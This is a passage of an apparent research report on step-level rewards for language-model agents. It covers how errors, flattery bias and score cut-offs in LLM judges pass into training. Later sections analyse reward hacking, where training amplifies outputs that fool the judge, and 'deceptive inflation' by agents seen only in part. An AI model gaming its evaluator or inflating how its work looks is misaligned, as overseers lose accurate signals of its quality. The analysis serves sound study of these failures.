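Feng and colleagues asked five expert annotators to compare the scores that SAVOIR's and Sotopia-RL's reward models gave to utterances in 14 hard SOTOPIA scenarios. When asked which model scored more fairly, meaning that it gave higher scores to utterances that contributed to the goal, the annotators preferred SAVOIR in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL in 15.7%. When asked which model better identified utterances that laid the groundwork for later success, they preferred SAVOIR in 62.9% and Sotopia-RL in 15.7%.

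These percentages are consistent with 70 judgments per question, one for each annotator and scenario, which would mean 47 against 11 on fairness, with 12 undecided. The five judgments of each scenario aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 14, the number of scenarios, than to 70. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

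SAVOIR's advantage is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. Its credit comes from simulated continuations, so people independently preferred scores that a kind of replay had produced. But the comparison is only relative, so the annotators could prefer SAVOIR's scores even if both models gave most utterances the wrong credit. The question about groundwork also somewhat favours SAVOIR, which was designed partly to identify utterances that lay groundwork.

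One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to establish the right score for a turn. Sophia is on holiday with her partner Eli and has back pain. Her goal is to sleep in a separate bed without hurting his feelings. When Eli offers to ask for a firmer mattress and extra pillows, Sophia thanks him warmly and then asks for separate beds. SAVOIR's reward model rates her reply as neutral, while the baseline models give it a high score.

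Feng and colleagues consider SAVOIR's score correct because a request at that moment could feel like a rejection. But Sophia has to make the request at some point to reach her goal, and she makes it politely, so someone could reasonably call this the decisive turn. Comparing the outcomes of this request with those of other ways of making it would be more informative than another opinion about the transcript.

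### Implicit rewards can depend heavily on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a more specific reason to doubt implicit rewards. They compare implicit reward models with explicit ones, in which a small output layer turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. They trained both types from the same language models, on the same preferences and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the two differed only in how they calculated the score.

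To analyse the difference, they first assume that training leaves the internal representations fixed. Let $h$ stand for the representation of a prompt and response. After one small update on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the explicit score of some other response $\bar y$ changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}} = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

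where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong preference. The score rises if the new response's representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Representations largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain as well.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two tokens' contexts multiplied by a coefficient. Take a token $u$ in the new response and a token $v$ in the preferred one, and let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token probabilities in their respective contexts. The coefficient is

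$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[u=v] - q(u) - p(v) + \sum_w p(w)\,q(w)$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 each to "salary" and "pay" in both contexts, and the preferred response says "salary". If the new response also says "salary", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If it says "pay", the coefficient is −0.5. When the contexts are similar, the update therefore raises the reward for "salary" and lowers it by the same amount for its synonym "pay". This happens because the two probabilities sum to 1, so making one word more likely makes the other less likely.

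In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were still perfectly accurate, but the implicit models chose the right response only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, with only eight responses to learn from, the models could do well in training by learning little more than the wording.

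The gaps were usually smaller in more realistic tests, which covered six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures show how often each type ranked a pair of responses correctly, in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Chat examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
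| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The paper's title is broader than these results. Implicit models did about 10 points better than explicit ones when trained on chat and tested on maths and code. But they did much worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, especially in maths, where their accuracy fell almost to chance. They also scored more than 10 points lower on ordinary new chat examples. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the new examples resembling the training data in meaning but not in wording.

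They also tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but couldn't produce a single correct route. This counts against that explanation.

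Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, so they didn't measure errors in step credit. But an implicit step reward is a sum of the same token terms, so the competition between words affects it too. If "What do similar jobs pay?" appears in several winning negotiations, the scoring model may give less credit to "How does the market value this role?", although the two questions serve the same purpose.

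iStar's continual updates should reduce this problem, because the scoring model keeps learning from the agent's latest wording. It isn't clear by how much. The loss on new chat examples suggests that wording can matter even when the test data closely resemble the training data.

### Choosing among whole trajectories

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared explicit rewards, implicit rewards and a model judge on agent tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model made five attempts at each task, and each method chose one of them. The reward models learned from three tasks: WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments. The overall test added six unfamiliar tasks, including games and the use of software tools. The last three columns of the table come from separate tests with an agent that had first learned from expert examples. Scores are average success or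 progress rates, in percent:

| How the attempt was chosen | Nine tasks overall | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, always taking the likeliest next token | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Explicit reward model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Model judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |

The explicit reward model was clearly the best overall, though the implicit one matched it on ALFWorld and came within 6 points on the other two familiar tasks. Using the judge was no better than making a single attempt, but the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model not trained for the job, so this result is weak evidence about stronger judges.

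The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of log ratios. The explicit model learned step values from a tree search, which repeatedly continued the task from intermediate points and averaged the results, while the implicit model learned only from the final scores of 16 complete attempts per task. The implicit model's lower scores could come from less information, from the way it calculates rewards, or from both.

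Choosing among complete attempts also depends only on the totals, so it doesn't test step credit. Xia and colleagues tested the explicit model on unfinished attempts, using a beam search that kept the best five of 25 at each step. This raised the overall score from 61.5 to 63.3, which suggests the model's scores were useful before the end of the task. They report no such result for the implicit model.

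### Standards other than opinion

When someone can establish what went wrong, step rewards can be checked against the known error, which is a firmer standard. Rafailov and colleagues' altered summary is a small example, because they knew exactly which words they had changed. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench use known errors on a larger scale in mathematics, testing whether a model can find the first mistaken step in a solution.

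An implicit reward doesn't directly show whether a step is right or wrong. A reward of zero means only that the scoring model and the reference policy assign the step the same probability, so the tester has to choose a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. A wrong step may also leave the value unchanged. If a solution is already beyond repair, the correct reward for a second mistake is about zero. Even a good result on a benchmark that labels steps as right or wrong would be weak evidence about negotiations, where people may disagree about whether a turn was a mistake.

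When the final answer is known, a method can measure progress towards it. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for agents that search documents for a short answer. After every tool call, a frozen language model calculates how probable the correct answer has become. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, the credit for the next call is

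$$\delta_k = \log\frac{-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon}{-\bar\ell_{k+1}+\epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in training. The quantity $-\bar\ell_k$ is the remaining gap, which would be zero if the model were certain of the answer. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.41, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02.

Even with a known answer, this measure can credit the wrong call. A search may return only a list of links, so the answer's probability doesn't jump until the agent opens the right document. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call part of the credit for progress made by the next two. This correction is reasonable, but the known answer doesn't determine how to divide the credit. The measure can't be applied to a salary negotiation, which has no correct answer whose probability the model could track.

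### What a decisive test would need

For an open-ended task, researchers could use replays to test implicit rewards without guessing which turns mattered. They would freeze the agent, the scoring model and the simulated partner, replay finished conversations several times from just before and just after a chosen turn, and check whether the implicit rewards predict the differences in average score. Because averaging reduces the effect of chance in the partner's replies, the replays could also show whether the implicit rewards credit turns for lucky replies.

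This test would take substantial but feasible computation. Suppose final scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the four salary negotiations. With 64 replays on each side, the difference would have a standard error of 0.25, small enough to detect an effect of half a point. Testing 300 turns this way would take 38,400 partial conversations, compared with the roughly 100,000 that one iStar run on SOTOPIA generates. Using eight replays on each side would take only 4,800. Eight replays are too few to measure any single turn well, but the results could still reveal an overall correlation if the analysis corrected for the noise.

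A few further checks would make the result much more convincing:

- The implicit rewards should predict the differences better than a turn's length or position does.
- Rewording a turn without changing its meaning should leave its reward almost unchanged.
- If the researcher inserts a damaging admission, the reward should fall at that turn and not at a later one.
- The researcher should compare the rewards with the best replays as well as the average ones, because with a small $\beta$ the theoretical forecast is close to the best possible outcome.

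No published study appears to have done this for an open-ended task. SAVOIR (Feng et al.) comes closest, but it uses simulations to produce rewards, not to check rewards from another source. It also compares an utterance with its absence instead of with other things the agent might have said.

If the judge that supplied the training preferences also scores the replays, the test can show whether the scoring model has divided that judge's opinion correctly among the turns, but not whether the opinion was right. People, or at least a judge from a different model family, would therefore have to score some of the replays.

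## How judges' errors pass into step rewards

Without a checker, nothing in the training process can correct the judge. Gandhi and colleagues write that "the judge defines the objective rather than estimating it". Therefore, even a scoring model that divides credit perfectly among the steps can only divide a score that reflects the judge's preferences.

How much a judge's mistakes distort the step rewards depends on whether they are random or consistent. The calculations below are original to this report, not published results. Unless stated otherwise, they assume Bradley-Terry preferences, deterministic transitions and enough comparisons, as the uniqueness result does.

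### Random mistakes

Suppose 10% of the preference labels flip at random. If a judge who made no such slips would prefer conversation A to conversation B with probability $p$, the recorded preference is

$$p' = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

The scoring model learns log odds, which shrink as follows:

| Preference without flips | Recorded preference | Log odds without flips | Recorded log odds | Share that remains |
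|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

The flips never change which conversation wins more often, but they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. The model will therefore tend to underestimate how much more a decisive step mattered than a minor one.

If the conversations are close in quality, all the score differences shrink by about the same factor, 0.8. By the formula for $V$, this has the same effect on the step rewards as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/0.8$ and then multiplying the rewards by 0.8. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0625 makes little difference, and iStar's standardisation removes the factor of 0.8.

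Standardising doesn't restore the lost precision, though, because it magnifies the noise along with the signal. For nearly even preferences, the flips shrink the signal to 0.8 of its original size but leave the sampling noise unchanged, so learning equally well takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons. For a preference of 0.90, it takes 2.6 times as many. With a fixed amount of data, if the signal and noise were equally large before the flips, the correlation between the step rewards and their correct values would fall from 0.71 to 0.62.

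Experiments with whole responses suggest that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the model ranked 80.4% of response pairs correctly on a standard test, close to its accuracy with clean labels. Accuracy fell to 75.7% with half replaced and to 53.2%, roughly chance, with all replaced. Such errors may harm step rewards more, because there is less evidence about each step than about the whole response.

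Using several judges reduces this kind of error. If three judges each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a preference of 0.90 gives log odds of 1.97, compared with 1.52 for a single judge. Extra judges help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging three scores removes 67% of the error variance if the errors are independent, but only 27% if their correlation is 0.6. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of agents that respond to computer break-ins, averages the scores of GPT, Claude and Gemini judges and warns that this is reliable only if the three don't share a bias.

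### A consistent taste for flattery

Suppose the judge adds a bonus $b$ for every flattering turn. If $F(\tau)$ is the number of such turns, the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for the score $R(\tau) + bF(\tau)$. The scoring model then reproduces these preferences exactly, but its scores include the bonus for flattery.

Let the reference policy flatter in a fraction $q$ of its turns, and suppose flattery changes nothing else in the conversation. The bias adds these amounts to the step rewards:

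$$\text{flattering turn: } b - \beta\log\!\big(1-q+q\,e^{b/\beta}\big), \qquad \text{other turn: } -\beta\log\!\big(1-q+q\,e^{b/\beta}\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, a flattering turn gains 0.38 and any other turn loses 0.12, a difference equal to the bonus $b$. The other turns lose credit because the scoring model compares them with an average that includes some flattery. More data make these figures more precise but don't move them towards zero.

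Standardising can make the problem worse. If eight conversations are about equally good, it may mainly magnify differences caused by the flattery bonus. On WebShop, the trajectory advantage comes from a checker and could partly offset a biased step reward. In SOTOPIA, both advantages come from the same judge, so the bias pushes them in the same direction.

Credit can go to turns other than the one the judge scored highly. If the judge gives a single bonus for a warm ending, the credit goes to whichever earlier turns made a warm ending more likely. Someone checking the step rewards for bias could easily overlook this.

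### What a cut-off does to the scores

Liu and colleagues use a cut-off at 6 for SOTOPIA, which treats the difference between 6.1 and 5.9 the same as the difference between 9 and 2. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of one point, the judge will score a conversation that deserves 6.5 below the cut-off 31% of the time, but one that deserves 9 only about 0.1% of the time.

These mistakes can create a preference between two conversations that belong on the same side of the cut-off. More rarely, they reverse a preference, which requires the judge to misplace both conversations in a pair. Suppose four conversations in a group of eight belong above the cut-off, and the judge misplaces each of the eight with probability 0.1. On average, the trainer gets 15.3 pairs, of which 13.0 are correct, 2.2 pair conversations from the same side and 0.2 are reversed. One misplaced conversation also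 affects several pairs, so the errors average out more slowly than they would if errors in different pairs were independent.

With a cut-off, the judge's leniency also matters. Adding a point to every score doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but it can change which conversations pass the cut-off. Suppose the four salary negotiations' scores rise from 8, 6, 6 and 4 to 9, 7, 7 and 5. With the original scores, only the best conversation passes, so the scoring model compares it with the other three and learns what made it succeed. After the increase, only the worst one fails, so the model learns what made that conversation fail.

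Real judges' scores can differ by this much. In Yu and colleagues' evaluation, the same behaviour-cloned agent averaged 6.06 on the hard scenarios with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and 7.19 with Qwen2.5-72B.

A group whose scores all fall on one side of the cut-off yields no pairs, even if they range from 7 to 10. If each conversation independently has a 90% chance of scoring above 6, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. These groups still train the agent through the trajectory advantage, but they don't train the scoring model.

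Finer scores can help even when they aren't more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions. For each written criterion, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when the stronger of two judges supplied them. Yet that judge's true-or-false verdicts agreed better with the majority verdict of three larger models than its ratings did. Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. The differences were small, at most about three points out of 100, and the rewards were for whole answers rather than individual steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about iStar's cut-off.

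A trainer can also avoid a cut-off by asking the judge to compare attempts directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared every pair of short stories in a group on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. For eight conversations, this method needs 28 comparisons per criterion instead of eight scores, and the judge still has to choose a winner when two conversations are equally good.

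Discarding doubtful pairs requires fewer resources. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), training the reward model on all available preferences led to a worse policy than training it only on pairs the method classed as robust. iStar could similarly require a gap of at least two points between a pair's two scores, though this would leave fewer pairs for training.

### GPT-4 and human raters on SOTOPIA

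In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters in SOTOPIA. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated 200 episodes, with several workers rating each character. The correlations between GPT-4's scores and the workers' average scores depended heavily on what they were rating:

| Dimension | Character played by a model | Character played by a person |
|---|---|---|
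| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| New knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not reported |

When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often scored higher than lower, particularly on social rules and secrets. These figures are for a June 2023 model and may not apply to its successors, but later work still relies on them. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) cites this comparison to justify using GPT-4o.

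A correlation of 0.71 may also overstate how well a judge can guide training. The 200 episodes involved different tasks and models, but group-based training compares one agent's attempts at one task. Suppose that, across all episodes, the true scores and the judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is then 0.71, and the judge orders 75% of pairs correctly if both are normally distributed. If the true scores within a group have a standard deviation of only 1 point and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the judge orders only 65% of pairs correctly.

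Yu and colleagues later had people score the goal completion of trained agents on the hard scenarios. Four trained annotators took part, and two of them rated each conversation:

| Agent | GPT-4o's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Trained on goal ratings | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Trained on goal, relationship and knowledge ratings | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-4o but gave scores 1.4 to 1.9 points lower. On iStar's scale, the average conversation would count as a success if GPT-4o scored it but a failure if people did. Adding the relationship and knowledge ratings raised GPT-4o's average score by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. People rated only 28 conversations per agent, so the true gain could be larger. GPT-4o's averages match the paper's main results and probably cover more conversations than people rated, which makes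 the comparison less exact.

Yu and colleagues recommend rating several dimensions because this divides a difficult judgment into simpler ones. It also makes the judge's priorities visible, but the trainer still has to choose which dimensions count. They did not reward their agent for keeping secrets, and its average secrets score on the full set was −0.61, compared with −0.09 after behaviour cloning. The score fell to −1.31 when they doubled the weight of the goal ratings.

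The dimensions may also be less independent than they look. *SocialGym* (2026) had a model score players of competitive games on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. Even without the goal dimension, the player who did better in the game got the higher average score in 81.0% of pairs, counting ties as half. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because winning can bring financial benefits, which are one of the dimensions. But the judge could also see who had won, and that may have influenced its other scores.

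ITPO can combine several reward signals, and Wang and colleagues do this by adding them. The scores from a model trained on the sum don't show whether a turn helped the goal or the relationship. Training a separate scoring model for each dimension would preserve that information but require more training.

### Newer judges and longer tasks

How well a judge agrees with people depends heavily on how concrete the question is. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) asked about specific written criteria, for phone agents and spoken conversations respectively. *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools during a dialogue, and *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, also asked for broader impressions. All four report Cohen's kappa, where 0 is again the agreement expected by chance:

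| Benchmark | What people and the judge assessed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Whether the agent met each criterion | 0.89 |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Whether the response met each criterion | 0.77 to 0.87, for six judges |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the agent completed the task | 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality | 0.53 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness of the dialogue | 0.70 |
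| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence of the dialogue | 0.51 |

The benchmarks use different judges and material, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found the same pattern with a single judge, GPT-4o. The judge and people each identified where a model gave in to a user. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 in debates, where the user took an explicit position, and 0.63 when a false assumption was only implied. Subtler qualities seem even harder to judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of intention and style correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 and 0.35, though on just 50 samples.

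Written criteria can make judging more consistent, but they can also replace the judge's taste with their author's. A list of dialogue skills may also fail to capture whether the agent completed the task. In *ToolTurns*, quality scores and task completion ranked the agents quite differently, with a correlation of 0.23.

Judges also tend to be better at ranking agents than at scoring individual conversations. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* put 84.3% of clearly different agents in the right order despite its kappa of 0.51, because averaging over many dialogues cancels some of the errors. Yu and colleagues found that five judges put three training methods in the same order on the hard scenarios. These results are more reassuring for evaluation than for training, which depends on comparing individual conversations by the same agent.

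Judges can miss more successes in long trajectories than in short ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels. Three judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but between 18% and 48% in the longest group, which included trajectories that hit the step limit. Length itself may not have caused the drop, since long trajectories may differ in other ways.

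The consistent direction of the error matters more for training than its cause. Suppose an agent succeeds twice at the same task, once in a few steps and once in many. The GPT-4o judge marks 88% of short successes and 36% of long ones as successful. If its errors are independent, its verdicts favour the short run 56% of the time and the long run 4% of the time. In the remaining cases, both runs get the same verdict, which produces no preference. An implicit reward trained on these preferences would penalise the extra steps, including any that made the success possible.

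Other judges are biased in the opposite direction. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), judges are known to prefer longer trajectories, and they tend to overlook calls to tools that don't exist and wrong values in calls to real ones. A judge can also err in both directions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge of phone agents disagreed with people on 148 criteria and was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69.

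Asking a judge the same question again is a poor test for such biases. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark, since rule-based scoring can miss successes. High agreement with people can also mislead. If 5% of conversations contain a serious mistake, a judge that never flags one still agrees with people 95% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this objection to studies that test whether judges' rankings match people's but not which mistakes the judges miss.

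### When people disagree

Human judges don't provide a single standard either. Crowd workers in the original SOTOPIA study agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two experts who knew the correct answers differed by an average of 10.67 points when they rated an agent's responses. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) reports that experts agreed with each other on 77% to 88% of judgments about spoken conversations, while Claude Opus 5 agreed with their majority 89.3% of the time. A model can therefore match the majority better than one expert matches another, partly because a majority is more stable than any single opinion.

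Agreement looks higher when researchers remove the difficult cases. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people agreed well on preferences between agent trajectories, with kappas from 0.71 to 0.86. But the benchmark paired strong trajectories with lower-ranked ones and kept only pairs on which a second model judgment confirmed the first. Eight similar conversations from the same agent are harder to compare.

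Raters can also disagree because they have different values. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the warmer of two negotiations, with log odds of 2, and 30% prefer the tougher one just as strongly. Together they choose the warmer one 65% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of only 0.63. The scoring model can't distinguish this from a population in which everyone slightly prefers warmth. If the trainer records only the majority's choice, the minority's view is lost.

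It therefore matters who the raters are. Crowd workers and trained annotators read a transcript and are shown the character's private goal. A specialist in salary negotiation might notice a missed opportunity that these raters overlook. The agent's conversation partner knows whether they felt pressured, but may not know what the agent was trying to achieve. The SOTOPIA studies don't compare these groups on the same conversations, so they don't show how much the step rewards would change if a different group supplied the preferences.

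### Experiments that change the judge

The most direct way to see how a judge affects training is to replace it and keep everything else the same. DRACO comes close. Gandhi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with the agent itself, which then wrote the criteria, judged its own attempts and cited the steps responsible. They made two further changes to help it. The agent reasoned before judging, and an attempt passed a criterion only if three separate calls all passed it. A simpler version had neither change. The figures are success rates in percent:

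| Test | GPT-5.4 as judge | Agent as judge | Agent as judge, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, standard tasks | 85.3 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| AppWorld, standard scenarios | 70.6 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 61.5 | 61.0 | 54.3 |
| AppWorld, challenge scenarios | 40.7 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Banking customer service | 20.4 | 21.1 | 18.6 |

With the weaker judge, the agent scored 4.2 points lower on standard tasks and lost more than that on whole scenarios, but its success on the banking test didn't fall. The agent never trained on the banking test, which has 97 tasks, so a difference of 0.7 points is less than one task. Each column comes from a single training run, and for the agent that judged itself, the standard-task result had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across checkpoints.

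To see what kinds of errors the agent made as a judge, Gandhi and colleagues had it judge the same cases as GPT-5.4, with one call and no reasoning. It gave the same verdict in 89.4% of 60,689 cases, but a judge that passed everything would have matched 72.0%. The agent passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. Its false-pass rate, measured against GPT-5.4, rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last.

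Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the less harmful error because it narrows the differences between attempts without reordering them. This holds on average if the judge is equally lenient towards every attempt. The expected differences in reward then shrink to about 68% of their original size, and GRPO's standardisation restores the scale, as with random flips. But each attempt was judged on only about six or seven criteria, so a few false passes can still change how the attempts rank. And if the agent, when judging itself, passes its own habitual mistakes more often than other mistakes, training will preserve them.

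The agent was much worse at writing criteria than at applying them. It reproduced only 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria, while GPT-5.4 reproduced 43% of its own when it wrote criteria for another attempt at the same task. When merging the proposals into one list, the agent kept an average of 15.3 criteria and GPT-5.4 kept 6.3, and a smaller share of the agent's criteria separated good attempts from bad ones. Weak criteria may therefore explain more of the lower success rate than wrong verdicts do.

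Experiments with single responses give mixed results. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 20-billion-parameter one, keeping the criteria and true-or-false format the same, the trained models' scores changed by between −0.1 and +3.2 points out of 100. The final grader came from the same family as the larger judge, which may have slightly favoured that judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) likewise found that three judges of different strengths produced comparably good models when all three applied the same criteria. But one judge, Claude Sonnet, rewarded longer answers, and the model trained with it hit the length limit more often.

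*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer difference between judges that reason before scoring and judges that score immediately. (This group did not develop iStar.) A larger model supplied the training labels for both kinds of judge and evaluated the models trained with them. After training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the larger model on a fixed set of responses. But only the reasoning judges produced models that the larger model rated highly. (The next section examines how those models earned their scores.) Giving written criteria to the judges that score immediately didn't close the gap. Agreement on existing responses is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will affect training.

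No published experiment appears to change only the judge while training an agent with implicit step rewards. WebShop would suit such an experiment because its checker could still measure the agent's real success. One run of iStar could flip 10% of the labels at random, and another could label the longest successful trajectories as failures. If the calculations above are right, more training data should largely repair the damage from the random flips but not remove the learned penalty on long successes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a similar design in mathematics, replacing 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labeled "correct".

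## What happens when training optimises against a judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary conversations can be badly wrong about a trained agent's conversations, because training makes whatever the judge overrates more common. Suppose all conversations are equally good, and the judge rates them accurately except for one in 1,000, which has some feature that makes the judge overrate it by 3 points in log odds. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an overrated conversation by $e^3$, or about 20, so these conversations make up 2% of the total after one round of training. If each round's trained agent becomes the reference policy for the next, as in iStar, their share rises to 29% after two rounds, 89% after three and 99.4% after four. The judge's average error grows from 0.003 points to almost 3, although the judge hasn't changed.

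Real training doesn't reach the best policy in each round, and it can't reinforce a feature that never appears in the agent's samples. But the example shows why testing a judge beforehand offers limited protection. A random sample of 200 ordinary conversations, the number used in SOTOPIA's original comparison with human raters, would have an 82% chance of containing no overrated conversations.

Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier research in which the reward used for training kept rising while true quality fell. They also cite evidence that DPO degrades similarly when the policy moves far from its reference, so expressing rewards as probability ratios doesn't prevent the problem.

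### Fresh trajectories don't correct the judge

iStar retrains its scoring model on the agent's latest trajectories, which is a good remedy for a model that has become out of date. Suppose a shopping agent finds a trick that the scoring model overrates. The checker marks those attempts as failures, and the next updates lower the trick's reward.

In SOTOPIA, the labels come from a judge. If the trick also fools the judge, the judge mislabels the new trajectories, and the updates raise the trick's reward. Liu and colleagues describe the alternating updates as a self-reinforcing loop in which better policies yield better preference data, but the same loop can reinforce a judge's mistake. iStar's stable training on WebShop is therefore weak evidence that it would be stable with a judge.

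Sotopia-RL has the opposite weakness, because its reward model stays fixed while the agent trains against it. But GPT-4o scores the agent after training, so a trick that fools only the reward model should lead to a low score.

Accurate step credit might make over-optimisation happen sooner. With an outcome reward alone, a turn that fools the judge shares its credit with every other turn in the conversation. A scoring model that has learned to recognise such turns would reward them directly, even in conversations that went badly. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

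### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some mistakes arise because the judge lacks information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a human evaluator who sees only part of each trajectory. From the visible part $o(\tau)$, the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what really happened, then prefers trajectories according to their expected score under that belief:

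$$R_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(\tau))}\big[R(\tau')\big]$$

$R_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is how good the trajectory looks, and $R$ is how good it is. Let $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ be their averages under a policy $\pi$. The evaluator's overestimate and underestimate of a trajectory are

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\,R_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)-R(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\,R(\tau)-R_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

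with averages $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy $\pi$ relative to another policy $\pi'$:

- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi')$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi')$. The policy looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi')$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi')$. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy is worse.

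Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and overjustification need not involve a false impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed one software package and may install a second. The evaluator reads only a log. A quiet installation logs errors but not success, so a silent log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. A detailed installation also logs success, but the evaluator dislikes the long output. Suppose success is worth 5 points, failure −1 and skipping the package 0, the long output costs 1 point, and half of all installations succeed. The table shows how good each option is on average, and how good it looks to an evaluator who thinks a silent log means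 success 10% or 90% of the time:

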